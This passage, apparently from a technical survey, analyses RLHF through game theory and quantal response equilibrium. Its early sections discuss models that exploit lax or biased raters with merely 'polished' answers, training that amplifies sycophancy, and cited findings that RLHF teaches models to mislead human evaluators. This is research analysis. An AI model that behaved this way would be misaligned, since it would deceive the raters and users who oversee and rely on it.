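In the original game, the noisier rater checks more. An error-free rater always checks if more than 25% of answers are polished and never checks if fewer are. The equilibrium is therefore at 25%, where the rater is indifferent and checks 29% of the time, just enough to keep the model at that rate. A rater with $\lambda = 5$ is also indifferent at 25%, but under the logit rule an indifferent rater checks half of the answers. That much checking gives polished answers a low expected reward, so the model produces fewer of them and the rater checks less often. In the resulting equilibrium, 14% of answers are polished and the rater checks 36% of all answers.

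Noise thus pulls the checking rate toward 50%. If the model's payoff for a sound answer is only 0.2, it has more incentive to give polished ones, and an error-free rater has to check 69% of the time. At $\lambda = 5$, noise now lowers that rate to 64%, and the share of polished answers rises from 25% to 36%. The noisy rater loses less than the error-free one in the first game and more in the second.

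With an error-free rater, the share of polished answers is 25% in both games, although the model's own payoffs differ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, explain why this happens in games where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, as with an auditor and a manager. In a Nash equilibrium where both players randomize, each player's behavior has to keep the other indifferent, so it depends only on the other's payoffs. When players respond noisily, their own payoffs matter too. A developer who raises the reward for sound answers will therefore get fewer polished ones only if raters are noisy. Error-free raters will check less instead, and the share of polished answers will stay the same.

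As in any quantal response equilibrium, the game also assumes that the rater knows how often answers are merely polished. This assumption was trivial when a policy played against its own copy, but a rater who skims an answer may never find out whether it was merely polished.

### Who moves first

In the standard pipeline, raters finish labeling before the policy trains, so the two do not adjust to each other. In the checking game, a rater with $\lambda = 5$ who sees only the reference policy's answers checks 32% of them. A policy trained against that fixed rate gives polished answers 20% of the time, compared with 14% in equilibrium. An error-free rater never checks, because only 10% of the reference policy's answers are polished, and a policy trained against this rater gives polished answers 86% of the time.

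Collecting new labels after each round of training doesn't necessarily fix this. The error-free rater now checks everything, the next policy gives almost no polished answers, the rater stops checking, and the share returns to 86%. With $\lambda = 5$ the swings are smaller, but the share still ends up alternating between about 1% and 38%. Smaller adjustments on both sides would reach the equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about adversarial training, where different update schedules give games with different solutions. Updating both sides at the same rate gives a simultaneous game, whereas letting one side converge before each update of the other gives a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

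A rater does better by committing to a checking rate in advance. If the developer announces that raters will check 49% of answers and enforces it, polished answers fall to 4% and the rater's average loss falls to 0.14, the lowest possible with any fixed rate. An error-free rater who decides case by case would not keep checking 49% of answers, because checking isn't worth the effort when only 4% are polished. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reports the same advantage for inspectors who can commit to their equilibrium strategy. The other party then complies for as long as any inspections remain.

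Studies that model alignment as a leader-follower game differ on who leads. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the leader is the provider of the reward model, who anticipates how the language model will respond and so may supply a reward that differs from the user's actual preferences. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan make the policy the leader. The follower is the reward model, which the developer keeps retraining on the policy's latest answers.

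A far-sighted policy would maximize the current reward plus a second term, which measures how giving an answer changes the retrained reward model and therefore later rewards. Ordinary training leaves this term out, so the policy moves toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented this in simulations and in an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model.

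The benefit of foresight depends on the new labels being right. In the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, retraining the reward model on true utility corrects the scores of overrated answers. Raters who save effort may not provide that correction. In the checking game, a far-sighted policy facing an error-free rater would keep the share of polished answers just below 25%, and the rater would never check.

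### Errors that training can exploit

Suppose that raters, besides being imprecise, have a fixed liking $b(y)$ for some feature of an answer, such as a familiar format. Xing shows that Bradley-Terry can still fit their choices perfectly, with the reward

$$r(y) = \lambda u(y) + b(y).$$

A smaller $\tau$ can offset random error, which appears only in $\lambda$, but it magnifies the bias $b$ as much as the utility. Suppose a sound answer has utility 1 higher than a polished one, $\lambda = 1$, and the reference gives the polished answer 10% of the time. If the bias toward polish is 0.8, the trained policy at $\tau = 0.1$ gives the polished answer 1.5% of the time. If the bias is 1.2, that rises to 45%, and lowering $\tau$ raises it further. With more careful raters, at $\lambda = 2$, the same bias of 1.2 is too small to rank the polished answer above the sound one, and the polished answer nearly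 disappears.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, more common if and only if the behavior has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the reference policy's answers. When $\tau$ is large, this means that answers with the behavior have a higher average reward than answers without it. If the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little of that behavior to amplify.

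At smaller values of $\tau$, average reward can be a poor guide to which answers training favors. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers correct the user, each with a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these have a reward of 0 while 5% are charming enough to get 3. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, and training at $\tau = 1$ reduces their share from 50% to 42%. But at $\tau = 0.5$, the few charming answers gain enough weight to raise the share to 74%. A developer who tested only the weaker setting, $\tau = 1$, would conclude that training reduces the problem.

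So far the bias $b$ has stayed fixed while the policy changed, but training can lead to answers that raters judge less accurately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training raised people's approval of a model's answers but hardly improved their correctness, and that people made more mistakes when they evaluated the trained model. Error rates measured on the reference policy's answers may therefore be too low for the trained policy.

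*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a state could persist. It treats the language model as a player whose view of the world cannot distinguish approval from correctness. The model's beliefs have to fit only the feedback on its own answers. If flattery earns approval, the feedback supports the belief that flattery is correct, so the model keeps flattering. Under other reward schemes the behavior cycles, much like the repeated retraining in the checking game. In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, players' choices are noisy but their beliefs are correct.

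Finding such a bias takes a different kind of data. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers raters who are biased on only a small share of prompts. Suppose they are biased on 1% of prompts and pick the worse answer 60% of the time on those. By Gaikwad's formula, cutting the expected loss to a twentieth takes about 150 judgments on affected prompts. A developer who can recognize such prompts has to screen about 15,000 to find that many. The calculation also assumes some way of telling which answer was really better, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

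## How well does quantal response describe people in experimental games?

In the checking game, the rater followed the logit rule and correctly anticipated how often the model gave polished answers. Economists have tested both assumptions on people who play games for money, where the payoffs provide the outside measure needed to separate precision from utility. (In this section, $\lambda$ is the precision of a person playing a game, per point of payoff.)

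### The early fits

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey showed that quantal response equilibrium (QRE), with a fitted $\lambda$, could explain why people departed from Nash equilibrium in several games. Other economists then reported good fits for auctions, bargaining and coordination games. Camerer, Ho and Chong concluded in 2004 that QRE "should replace Nash as the static benchmark" for other models (quoted in Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*).

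The traveler's dilemma is one of the games that quantal response describes best. Two players each name a number from a fixed range. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and the player who named it also gets a bonus. Each player does best by naming a number slightly below the other's, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest number allowed, whether the bonus is large or small. In experiments by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, people named lower numbers when the bonus was larger. QRE predicts this because a player who is undercut loses little when the bonus is small. Noisy players then often name high numbers, which gives others a reason to name high numbers too. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of the game, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the top of the range, while the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom. A single $\lambda$ was enough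 to explain how behavior changed with the bonus.

Most early fits were less demanding tests of QRE. QRE includes Nash equilibrium as a limiting case, so with a fitted $\lambda$ it can hardly fit the data worse than Nash does. Most studies also estimated a new $\lambda$ for each version of a game, and McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of $\lambda$ changed as players gained experience.

Haile and colleagues point to a three-by-three game from the 1995 paper, in which each player has one option that can lose 15 points and never gains any. When $\lambda$ is above a certain level, QRE predicts that players will almost never choose this option. Only the split between the other two options is left to explain, and varying $\lambda$ can produce almost any split in which the Nash option is at least as common as the other. A close fit to this game is therefore weak evidence for QRE.

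### Twelve games and a correction

*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) reports a larger test with 864 students at the University of Bonn. The test used 12 games, each with two options per player and a single equilibrium in which both players randomize. Six of the games were constant-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. The students played in groups of eight, with four in each role. Each group played a single game 200 times with random rematching, and the players learned their opponent's choice after every round. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game, and six groups played each of the others.

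In game 1, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Choosing up earns player 1 ten points against left and none against right, while choosing down earns nine against left and ten against right. Player 2 gets the rest of a fixed total. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses up 9% of the time and player 2 chooses left 91% of the time. The students chose up 8% of the time and left 69% of the time, so the equilibrium was close for player 1 but about 22 percentage points too high for player 2.

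Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three newer theories. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven of the opponents' past choices and picks the best reply to that sample. In game 1, up is the best reply only if all seven choices were left, and left is the best reply only if all seven were down. If $p$ is the probability of up and $q$ the probability of left, then $p = q^7$ and $q = (1-p)^7$, which gives $p$ = 6% and $q$ = 66%. Players respond to their samples without error, so the noise comes from the samples being small.

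In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls the payoffs from six uses of each option and picks the option with the higher total. In the third theory, impulse balance equilibrium, the player reacts to missed payoffs instead of optimizing. After each round, the player feels a pull toward the other option if it would have paid more. The pull grows with the payoff missed, and any loss below the amount the player could have secured counts double. In equilibrium, the pulls in the two directions balance.

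Selten and Chmura measured each theory's error by squaring the difference between the predicted and observed frequency of up in each group, then adding the squared difference for left. They averaged this sum over the groups that played each game, then over the 12 games. Because groups playing the same game differed, no theory could have had an error below 0.006. The error was 0.032 for Nash equilibrium, 0.028 for QRE, 0.012 for action sampling, and 0.010 for both payoff sampling and impulse balance.

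QRE did badly in the original ranking because its fitted $\lambda$ of 8.84 made its predictions almost the same as those of Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, found computational errors in the study behind that ranking. Their 2011 published comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reports that after correction Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and the other four theories perform about equally well.

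Solving game 1 again with a lower $\lambda$ shows how much the prediction depends on it. The QRE conditions are $p = \sigma(\lambda(11q - 10))$ and $q = \sigma(\lambda(1 - 11p))$. The last column of the table is the squared distance between each prediction and the average of the 12 groups.

| Theory | Up | Left | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% | 0.048 |
| QRE, $\lambda = 8.84$ | 7% | 88% | 0.037 |
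| QRE, $\lambda = 1$ | 4% | 63% | 0.005 |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% | 0.012 |
| Payoff sampling | 7% | 65% | 0.002 |
| Action sampling | 6% | 66% | 0.001 |
| Observed | 8% | 69% | |

In their reply to the comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four theories were equal. They compared the theories' errors across the 108 groups with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly swapping two theories' labels would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Over all the games, payoff sampling beat QRE at the 5% significance level and action sampling did so at the 10% level. Impulse balance beat QRE only in the non-constant-sum games. QRE did not significantly beat any of the other three theories in any comparison.

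Both summaries describe the same corrected data. Nash equilibrium fits much worse than the other models, which differ only slightly from one another, though those differences seldom favor QRE.

The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance worked. Brunner and colleagues suspected that it worked because it gives losses double weight. They reanalyzed older experiments and found that QRE and the two sampling theories did better than impulse balance once those theories also gave losses extra weight. Selten and colleagues answered that this result came from one game. In their own 12 games, extra weight on losses made Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories perform worse and made no overall difference to QRE. They prefer impulse balance because it has no parameter to fit, so it makes a definite prediction before anyone collects data.

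### A theory that could fit anything

Haile and colleagues raised a more basic objection. QRE in its general form lets the noise on each option follow any distribution with mean zero. They proved that this freedom allows a QRE to match any observed choice frequencies in any game, as long as every option has positive probability, so more data from the same game would not help test the theory.

Goeree and colleagues give a simple example in which the theory predicts that a person picks the worse of two options 90% of the time. Option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. Option 2 has no noise. The noise on option 1 is $+2$ with probability 0.9 and $-18$ with probability 0.1, so its mean is zero, because $0.9 \times 2 = 0.1 \times 18$. Nine times out of ten, option 1 appears to be worth 3, and the person chooses it.

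The trick also works when both noise terms have the same distribution, provided that they are correlated. Suppose the noise on option 2 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, and the noise on option 1 is that draw plus 2, minus 20 if the result is above 20. Both terms are then uniform between 0 and 20, and subtracting 10 from each makes their means zero. Option 1's noise is 2 higher than option 2's in 90% of draws, which is enough to overcome its lower payoff.

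The construction extends easily to games. Once we know how often the other players chose each option, we can calculate the expected payoff of each of a given player's options and apply the construction to those payoffs. Repeating this for each player produces a QRE that matches the data exactly.

The logit version can still be falsified, because it assumes that the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution. The theorem shows that the model would rule nothing out without these additional assumptions. Researchers usually chose them for convenience, so a poor fit may mean only that the noise has a different shape.

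Goeree and colleagues replied by placing restrictions on how people respond to payoffs instead of on the noise. In their regular QRE, response functions must satisfy the four axioms introduced earlier. The construction above violates monotonicity, the most important axiom here, which requires people to choose a better option more often than a worse one.

They use a version of matching pennies to show how much this rules out. The row player chooses up or down and the column player chooses left or right. Row wins at (up, left) and (down, right), and Column wins otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, except that Row gets 9 at (up, left). Let $q$ be the probability of up and $p$ the probability of left. Row gets $10p - 1$ on average from up and $1 - 2p$ from down, so up is better if $p$ is above 1/6. Left is better for Column if $q$ is below 1/2.

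If Row played up less than half the time, left would be better for Column, who would then play it more than half the time. That would make up better for Row, who would then play it more than half the time, a contradiction. So the probability $q$ that Row plays up is at least 1/2. It follows that the probability $p$ that Column plays left is at most 1/2. It is also at least 1/6, because otherwise Row would prefer down. Only a sixth of all possible pairs $(p, q)$ fall within these limits. With any other prize above 1 in place of the 9, the share is still at most a quarter.

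Regular QRE also predicts that Row plays up more often when the prize for up and left increases, whereas in the Nash equilibrium Row's own prize makes no difference, as in the checking game. Several experiments have found that people respond to their own payoffs in this way. But when Goeree, Holt and Palfrey ran such a game in the laboratory, they had to add risk aversion to fit the data because independent and identically distributed noise was not enough.

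Some of Selten and Chmura's averages also lie outside the permitted region. Game 7 is game 1 with a constant added to player 1's payoffs whenever player 2 chooses right, and to player 2's payoffs whenever player 1 chooses up. Neither player's own choice affects whether that player gets the extra points, so a logit QRE predicts the same behavior in both games. But player 1 chose up 8% of the time in game 1 and 14% in game 7, while player 2 chose left 69% of the time in game 1 and 56% in game 7. In four of the other five pairs of games, player 1 also chose up more often in the modified version. One possible reason is generosity, since up gives player 2 extra points in the modified games, and students in a pilot experiment had often reported trying to cooperate.

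In game 7, right pays player 2 more than left whenever player 1 chooses up more than 9% of the time. Player 1 chose up 14% of the time, yet player 2 chose left more than half the time. Quantal response cannot produce this combination at any value of $\lambda$. This evidence against the model is not conclusive, because averages over 200 rounds may hide changes in play.

### Why a stable λ matters

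In the matching-pennies game, each further assumption narrows what logit QRE predicts. If Row and Column can have different precisions, a logit QRE can produce any point in the interior of the permitted region. If they share one $\lambda$, the possible points lie on a curve. For example, Row plays up 76% of the time and Column plays left 26% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 54% and 17% at $\lambda = 10$. If we already know $\lambda$ from a different game, the theory predicts a single point.

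Suppose people play exactly as predicted for $\lambda = 1$, and we then raise the prize from 9 to 19. With the same $\lambda$, up should rise from 76% to 88% and left should fall from 26% to 18%. If we may refit $\lambda$ to any value between 0.5 and 2, the prediction for up could be anywhere from 91% down to 75%. The theory could then fit almost no response to the higher prize as easily as a large one.

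Selten and Chmura used one $\lambda$ for all 12 games because a two-by-two game yields only two frequencies, and fitting a parameter to each game "does half the job of predicting two numbers". They noted that other studies had reported much better fits for QRE, but with a separate $\lambda$ for each game.

The estimates vary widely. In their comment, Brunner and colleagues fitted QRE to the 12 games and to older matching-pennies data, in some cases with extra weight on losses. Selten and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0, which means random choice, to 3.62. Estimates for the sampling theories were no more stable. The best-fitting sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. Some of these estimates came from only eight groups of players, so part of the variation may be chance.

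Other studies found the same problem. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber could not fit their asymmetric games with one $\lambda$ for both players and proposed separate ones. Camerer, Ho and Chong reported that a fixed noise distribution predicted poorly across games, and suggested that the noise changes with the size of the payoffs. The problem is partly one of units, because the model's predictions depend only on the product of $\lambda$ and the payoffs. A constant $\lambda$ therefore implies that people are far more precise when the stakes are higher.

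Haile and colleagues propose tests that need no particular noise distribution, only the assumption that it stays the same when the payoffs change. Suppose a game has three options, and a change to it raises the expected payoff of A by 3 points and of B by 1 point but leaves C's unchanged, given how the opponents actually play. Under that assumption, people must choose A at least as often as before and C no more often. The experimenter can calculate the expected payoffs from the observed choices, without solving for an equilibrium.

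In a related test, the experimenter removes one of a player's options. If the noise stays the same, quantal response predicts that the player won't choose any of the remaining options less often. Removing the option may also change how the opponent behaves, which would make the result hard to interpret. The experimenter can prevent this by giving the opponent payoffs that don't depend on the player's choice.

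### Noisy responses or mistaken beliefs?

The assumption that people hold correct beliefs about how others play is more plausible after 200 rounds with feedback than in a game they have never seen.

Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) compared this approach with QRE in 17 games. In four sessions, 74 students from Caltech and UCLA played each game once.

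One of the games is matching pennies with duplicate options. Row can choose up or either of two identical copies of down, and Column can choose left or either of two identical copies of right. Row earns 50 for playing up against left, 20 for playing down against right, and 10 otherwise. Column earns 20 for playing left against down or right against up, and 10 otherwise. The table compares the students' choices with the best fit of each model.

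| Choice | Observed | QRE, $\lambda = 0.12$ | Cognitive hierarchy, average level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 78% | 51% | 73% |
| Column plays left | 71% | 33% | 50% |

Row played up 78% of the time, so right would have earned Column 17.8 points on average and left only 12.2. Most Column players still chose left. More noise cannot explain this, because noise alone would push the share of players choosing left toward a third.

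A mistaken belief easily explains it. If Column expects Row to pick at random among the three options, Column expects down two thirds of the time, because two of the three options are down. Left then earns 16.7 on average and right 13.3, so left is the best reply. Row can reason the same way, since up earns 23.3 on average against a random opponent and down earns 16.7. The cognitive hierarchy model fits better because about a third of its players are at level 1 and reason this way.

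In another game, QRE predicted choices better than the cognitive hierarchy model did. The game has three options, and C is the best reply to C. The students chose A 17% of the time, B 20% and C 63%, and QRE with $\lambda = 1.05$ predicts 11%, 25% and 64%. The cognitive hierarchy model fit no better than predicting a third for each option. It assumes reasoning that starts from a random opponent. B is the best reply to that opponent and A is the best reply to B, so this reasoning doesn't lead to C.

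The fit is slightly worse than it looks. Against the students' actual choices, the more popular option, C, would have earned 50.7 points on average, less than the 53.0 for B. With 74 choices, this reversal could easily be chance. The two estimates of $\lambda$ also differ almost ninefold, although the games had payoffs of similar size and the players came from the same pool.

Rogers and colleagues combine the two approaches by letting precision vary between people. In their heterogeneous QRE, each player has a private $\lambda$ and everyone knows how $\lambda$ is distributed in the population, so beliefs are still correct on average. In a second version, truncated QRE, players know about people less precise than some limit but don't imagine anyone more precise, so they underestimate how well others play.

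The cognitive hierarchy model is a limiting case of truncated QRE. If players at level $k$ have precision $k\gamma$ and recognize only lower levels, then level 0 chooses at random, and every higher level approaches an exact best reply as $\gamma$ grows. In the limit, the predictions match those of the cognitive hierarchy model. The usual QRE is another special case, in which all players have the same precision $\lambda$ and know this. The models fitted about equally well in most of the 17 games, but in some games Rogers and colleagues found significant evidence that people differed in precision and underestimated one another.

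A comparison on a broader set of games supports the same combination. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published datasets of two-player games that people played without a chance to learn. They repeatedly divided the data at random, estimated each model's parameters on one part, and scored the model by the probability it gave to the choices in the other part. This procedure penalizes models that overfit one sample.

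Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, was the most accurate model on the pooled data and the best or nearly the best on each dataset. It has three levels, and players at levels 1 and 2 respond by the logit rule instead of best responding exactly. A level-2 player's belief about how precise level-1 players are may be wrong. The model predicted better than QRE, which includes noise but assumes correct beliefs, and better than the cognitive hierarchy, which has limited reasoning but no noise above level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that noisy response and limited reasoning are separate phenomena and that a good model needs both.

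Wright and Leyton-Brown's parameter estimates suggest caution in reading such models literally. Camerer, Ho and Chong had recommended an average level of 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model, but the estimate from the pooled data was between 0.51 and 0.59. An average of 0.55 would mean that 58% of people are at level 0 and choose completely at random. More probably, the model counts ordinary errors as level-0 play because it has no other way to account for them. The fitted parameters of quantal level-k were also hard to reconcile with their intended meaning. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found that a simpler model, in which players respond noisily to a mixture of all the lower levels, predicted better.

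### Noise that changes with the game

All of these comparisons rely on games that researchers selected, often because a particular theory did well or badly on them. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues instead had a computer generate 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416 decision problems. They recruited 4,900 people online, and the 4,673 who finished made 20 choices each, or 93,460 in total. Every choice involved a new game and a new opponent, and nobody saw any results until the end. The bonus was one cent for each point earned in one randomly selected game.

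To find out how predictable the choices were, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the eight payoffs how often people chose each option. They then scored each theory by its completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{network}}}.$$

$E$ is the mean squared error on games not used for fitting. A theory that predicts no better than random choice scores 0%, and one that matches the network scores 100%. This scale is more useful than raw error because each decision problem had only about 39 recorded choices, so even a perfect theory would miss the observed frequencies by several percentage points.

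| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with fixed noise | 82% |
| Level 2 with fixed noise and fixed beliefs about the other player's noise | 86% |
| Level 1 with noise that varies by game | 91% |
| Level 2 with noise and beliefs about noise that vary by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with levels, noise and beliefs that vary by game | 97% |

All the models except Nash equilibrium also include risk aversion. The level-1 model in the second row captures 82% of what the network can predict, even though its player ignores the opponent's payoffs, assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose either option, and responds noisily. The choice of games contributes to this high figure. In about two thirds of them, at least one player has an option that is better whatever the other does, so that player's best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent.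 Zhu and colleagues also excluded games in which every equilibrium requires randomizing, so their sample contains none of the kind that Selten and Chmura studied.

The main comparison does not include QRE itself, which is not a special case of these level-k models. The results therefore support noisy response more directly than they count against equilibrium. The 96% model does provide some evidence on beliefs. People's precision in responding averaged 9.28, but the precision they attributed to the other player averaged only 1.09. In a QRE with a common $\lambda$, the two numbers would be equal. The low value could mean that people think others are careless, but as Wright and Leyton-Brown note about quantal level-k, it can also represent a belief that some opponents choose at random.

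The improvement from 82% to 91% comes from letting precision depend on the game. A second neural network reads the payoffs and outputs a value of $\lambda$, which the usual logit rule then uses. The scores come from games outside the training set, where fitting accidents in the training data wouldn't help, so the variation in $\lambda$ that troubled Selten and colleagues is at least partly systematic. Selten and colleagues, like Selten and Chmura, had asked for a way to calculate such parameters from the structure of the game. The network provides one, although it doesn't explain why some games produce more noise.

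Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predict the network's estimates. People are less precise when finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning and when the options involve trade-offs that are hard to compare. Precision also depends on the variance and scale of the payoffs, and on inequality and asymmetry between the players. They combined these features into an index of complexity. At the same difference in expected payoff, people's choices are closer to 50-50 in games with a high index.

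They tested the index in a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants who also rated their confidence that each choice was their best. In the more complex games, people again responded less strongly to payoff differences. They also took longer to decide (a correlation of 0.23 with the index) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). Each correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation. But the index was built without response times or confidence, so they are independent evidence that it measures difficulty. A single $\lambda$ for every game averages over differences in difficulty, as does the single precision that a standard reward model assumes for every pair of answers.

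## Do people who rate model outputs fit the logistic model, and what can training do if they do not?

Someone who rates two answers chooses between them without facing an opponent, so the most relevant findings from experiments on games are those about noisy response. People tend to make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, and they are less precise when options are hard to compare. The findings about mistaken beliefs matter less, except where raters try to steer the model or guess how often it will be wrong.

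The logistic model is harder to test on raters than on players in experimental games, because a rater's utilities are hidden. An experimenter who offers 50 points for one option and 20 for another knows the gap and can plot choice rates against it. When a rater compares just two answers, the logistic curve can fit any choice rate, because some utility gap always matches it. A wrong curve can be detected only when several pairs share answers, so that their utility gaps have to add up. Estimates of $\lambda$ from games do not help, because they are per point of payoff and a rater usually loses no money by marking the worse answer.

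### Agreement between raters

The contractors who labeled comparisons for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs of answers were equally hard, each contractor picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$ is about 0.73. But the contractors would also have agreed this often if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and flipped coins on the rest. Under Bradley-Terry, the scores of the two answers in each pair would differ by about 1.6 points in the first case, and by either zero or infinity in the second.

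Only repeated labels of the same pairs can separate these cases, and such labels are rare. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that an answer in a typical reward-modeling dataset appears in only one comparison. A direct test of the logistic curve would not need very many labels, though. In the earlier example where half of the raters clicked at random, A beat C 75% of the time instead of the 88% that the logistic model predicted. About 150 judgments of each of the three pairs would detect that misfit four times out of five.

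A looser test compares a reward model with a model that does not have to give each answer a score. Munos and colleagues' preference model, which can represent cycles and unequal noise, agreed with human raters only slightly more often than a reward model did. This suggests that Bradley-Terry misses only a small part of raters' preferences.

Evidence for cycles in individual preferences comes mostly from choices other than rating model outputs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by May (1954) and Tversky (1969). It also cites Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) for the point that people's choices are often inconsistent. These experiments cannot settle how often a rater of long answers would repeat a choice.

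### What wins votes in a French arena

The French government runs compar:IA, a public website where people send a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. The voters were members of the public, not AI judges. The researchers gave each of 116 models a Bradley-Terry score and added terms for differences in the form of the two answers:

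$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\Big(m - m' + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the scores of the models that wrote the answers, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's weight. The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

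| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on the answer's length. The formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headers, lists and bold text.

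These effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. But training can magnify them. If the whole effect of bold text were a bias and a reward model learned it from such votes, a policy trained at $\tau = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the answer with more bold text by $1.11^{10}$, or about 2.8.

The weights also vary with the situation. A standard deviation of extra bold text went with 15.8% higher odds when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. These differences may not mean that reading more makes people care less about appearance, because users decide whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest.

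The study assumes the logistic curve and does not test it. The published data have no user identifiers, so one cannot check whether the same person votes consistently. With all the features, the fitted model identifies the winner of only 64% of the votes. The other 36% include voters' errors, differences in taste, and cases where the language model with the lower score wrote the better answer, so one cannot infer the voters' precision from this figure.

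### Learning the curve from the data

If the logistic curve may be wrong, one can try to estimate the curve along with the policy. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

$$P(y \succ y') = F\big(u(y) - u(y')\big),$$

where $F$ is an unknown curve that rises from 0 to 1. Let $h(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ measure how much more often the optimal policy gives an answer than the reference does. As in direct preference optimization (DPO), $u(y)$ equals $\tau h(y)$ plus a constant, which cancels in the difference. Therefore

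$$P(y \succ y') = F\big(\tau(h(y) - h(y'))\big) = G\big(h(y) - h(y')\big), \qquad G(z) = F(\tau z).$$

Choices now depend on the policy through a single number, the difference in $h$. Econometricians call this a single-index model. Since $G$ is unknown anyway, it can absorb both the penalty weight and the raters' precision. The developer no longer needs to know either value, but must choose a KL budget and rescale $h$ until the policy meets it.

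If A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, the two reward gaps must be equal, even if the curve relating gaps to win rates is unknown. The gap between A and C is then twice as large. With enough overlapping comparisons of this kind, the data determine all the gaps up to a common factor, which is enough to find the best policy for a fixed KL budget.

Kallus's simulations use the curve that would arise if a rater with $\lambda = 4$ gave an undeserved bonus to one of the two answers, picked by a coin flip. With a bonus of 1.5, the better answer wins 56% of the time at a utility gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. Bradley-Terry would turn these rates into reward gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so doubling the utility gap would make the reward gap more than 11 times as large.

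Kallus proposes three ways to train a policy without knowing $G$.

The first method alternates between fitting the curve and updating the policy. Given the current policy, it sorts all comparisons by the difference in $h$ and fits the best curve that never falls. For example, if the win rates in three successive groups of equal size are 55%, 52% and 70%, it merges the first two groups at 53.5%. It then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the policy to make the labels more probable.

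The second method estimates the win rate at each value of the difference by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values. Errors in this estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The method does not require the curve to rise, so it cannot by itself distinguish the best policy from one that favors the worst answers. A final check against the labels shows which of the two it has found.

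The third uses only rankings. Let $s_i$ be the amount by which the policy favors the winner of comparison $i$ over the loser, relative to the reference. DPO tries to make each $s_i$ large on its own. Kallus's method takes two comparisons at a time and minimizes

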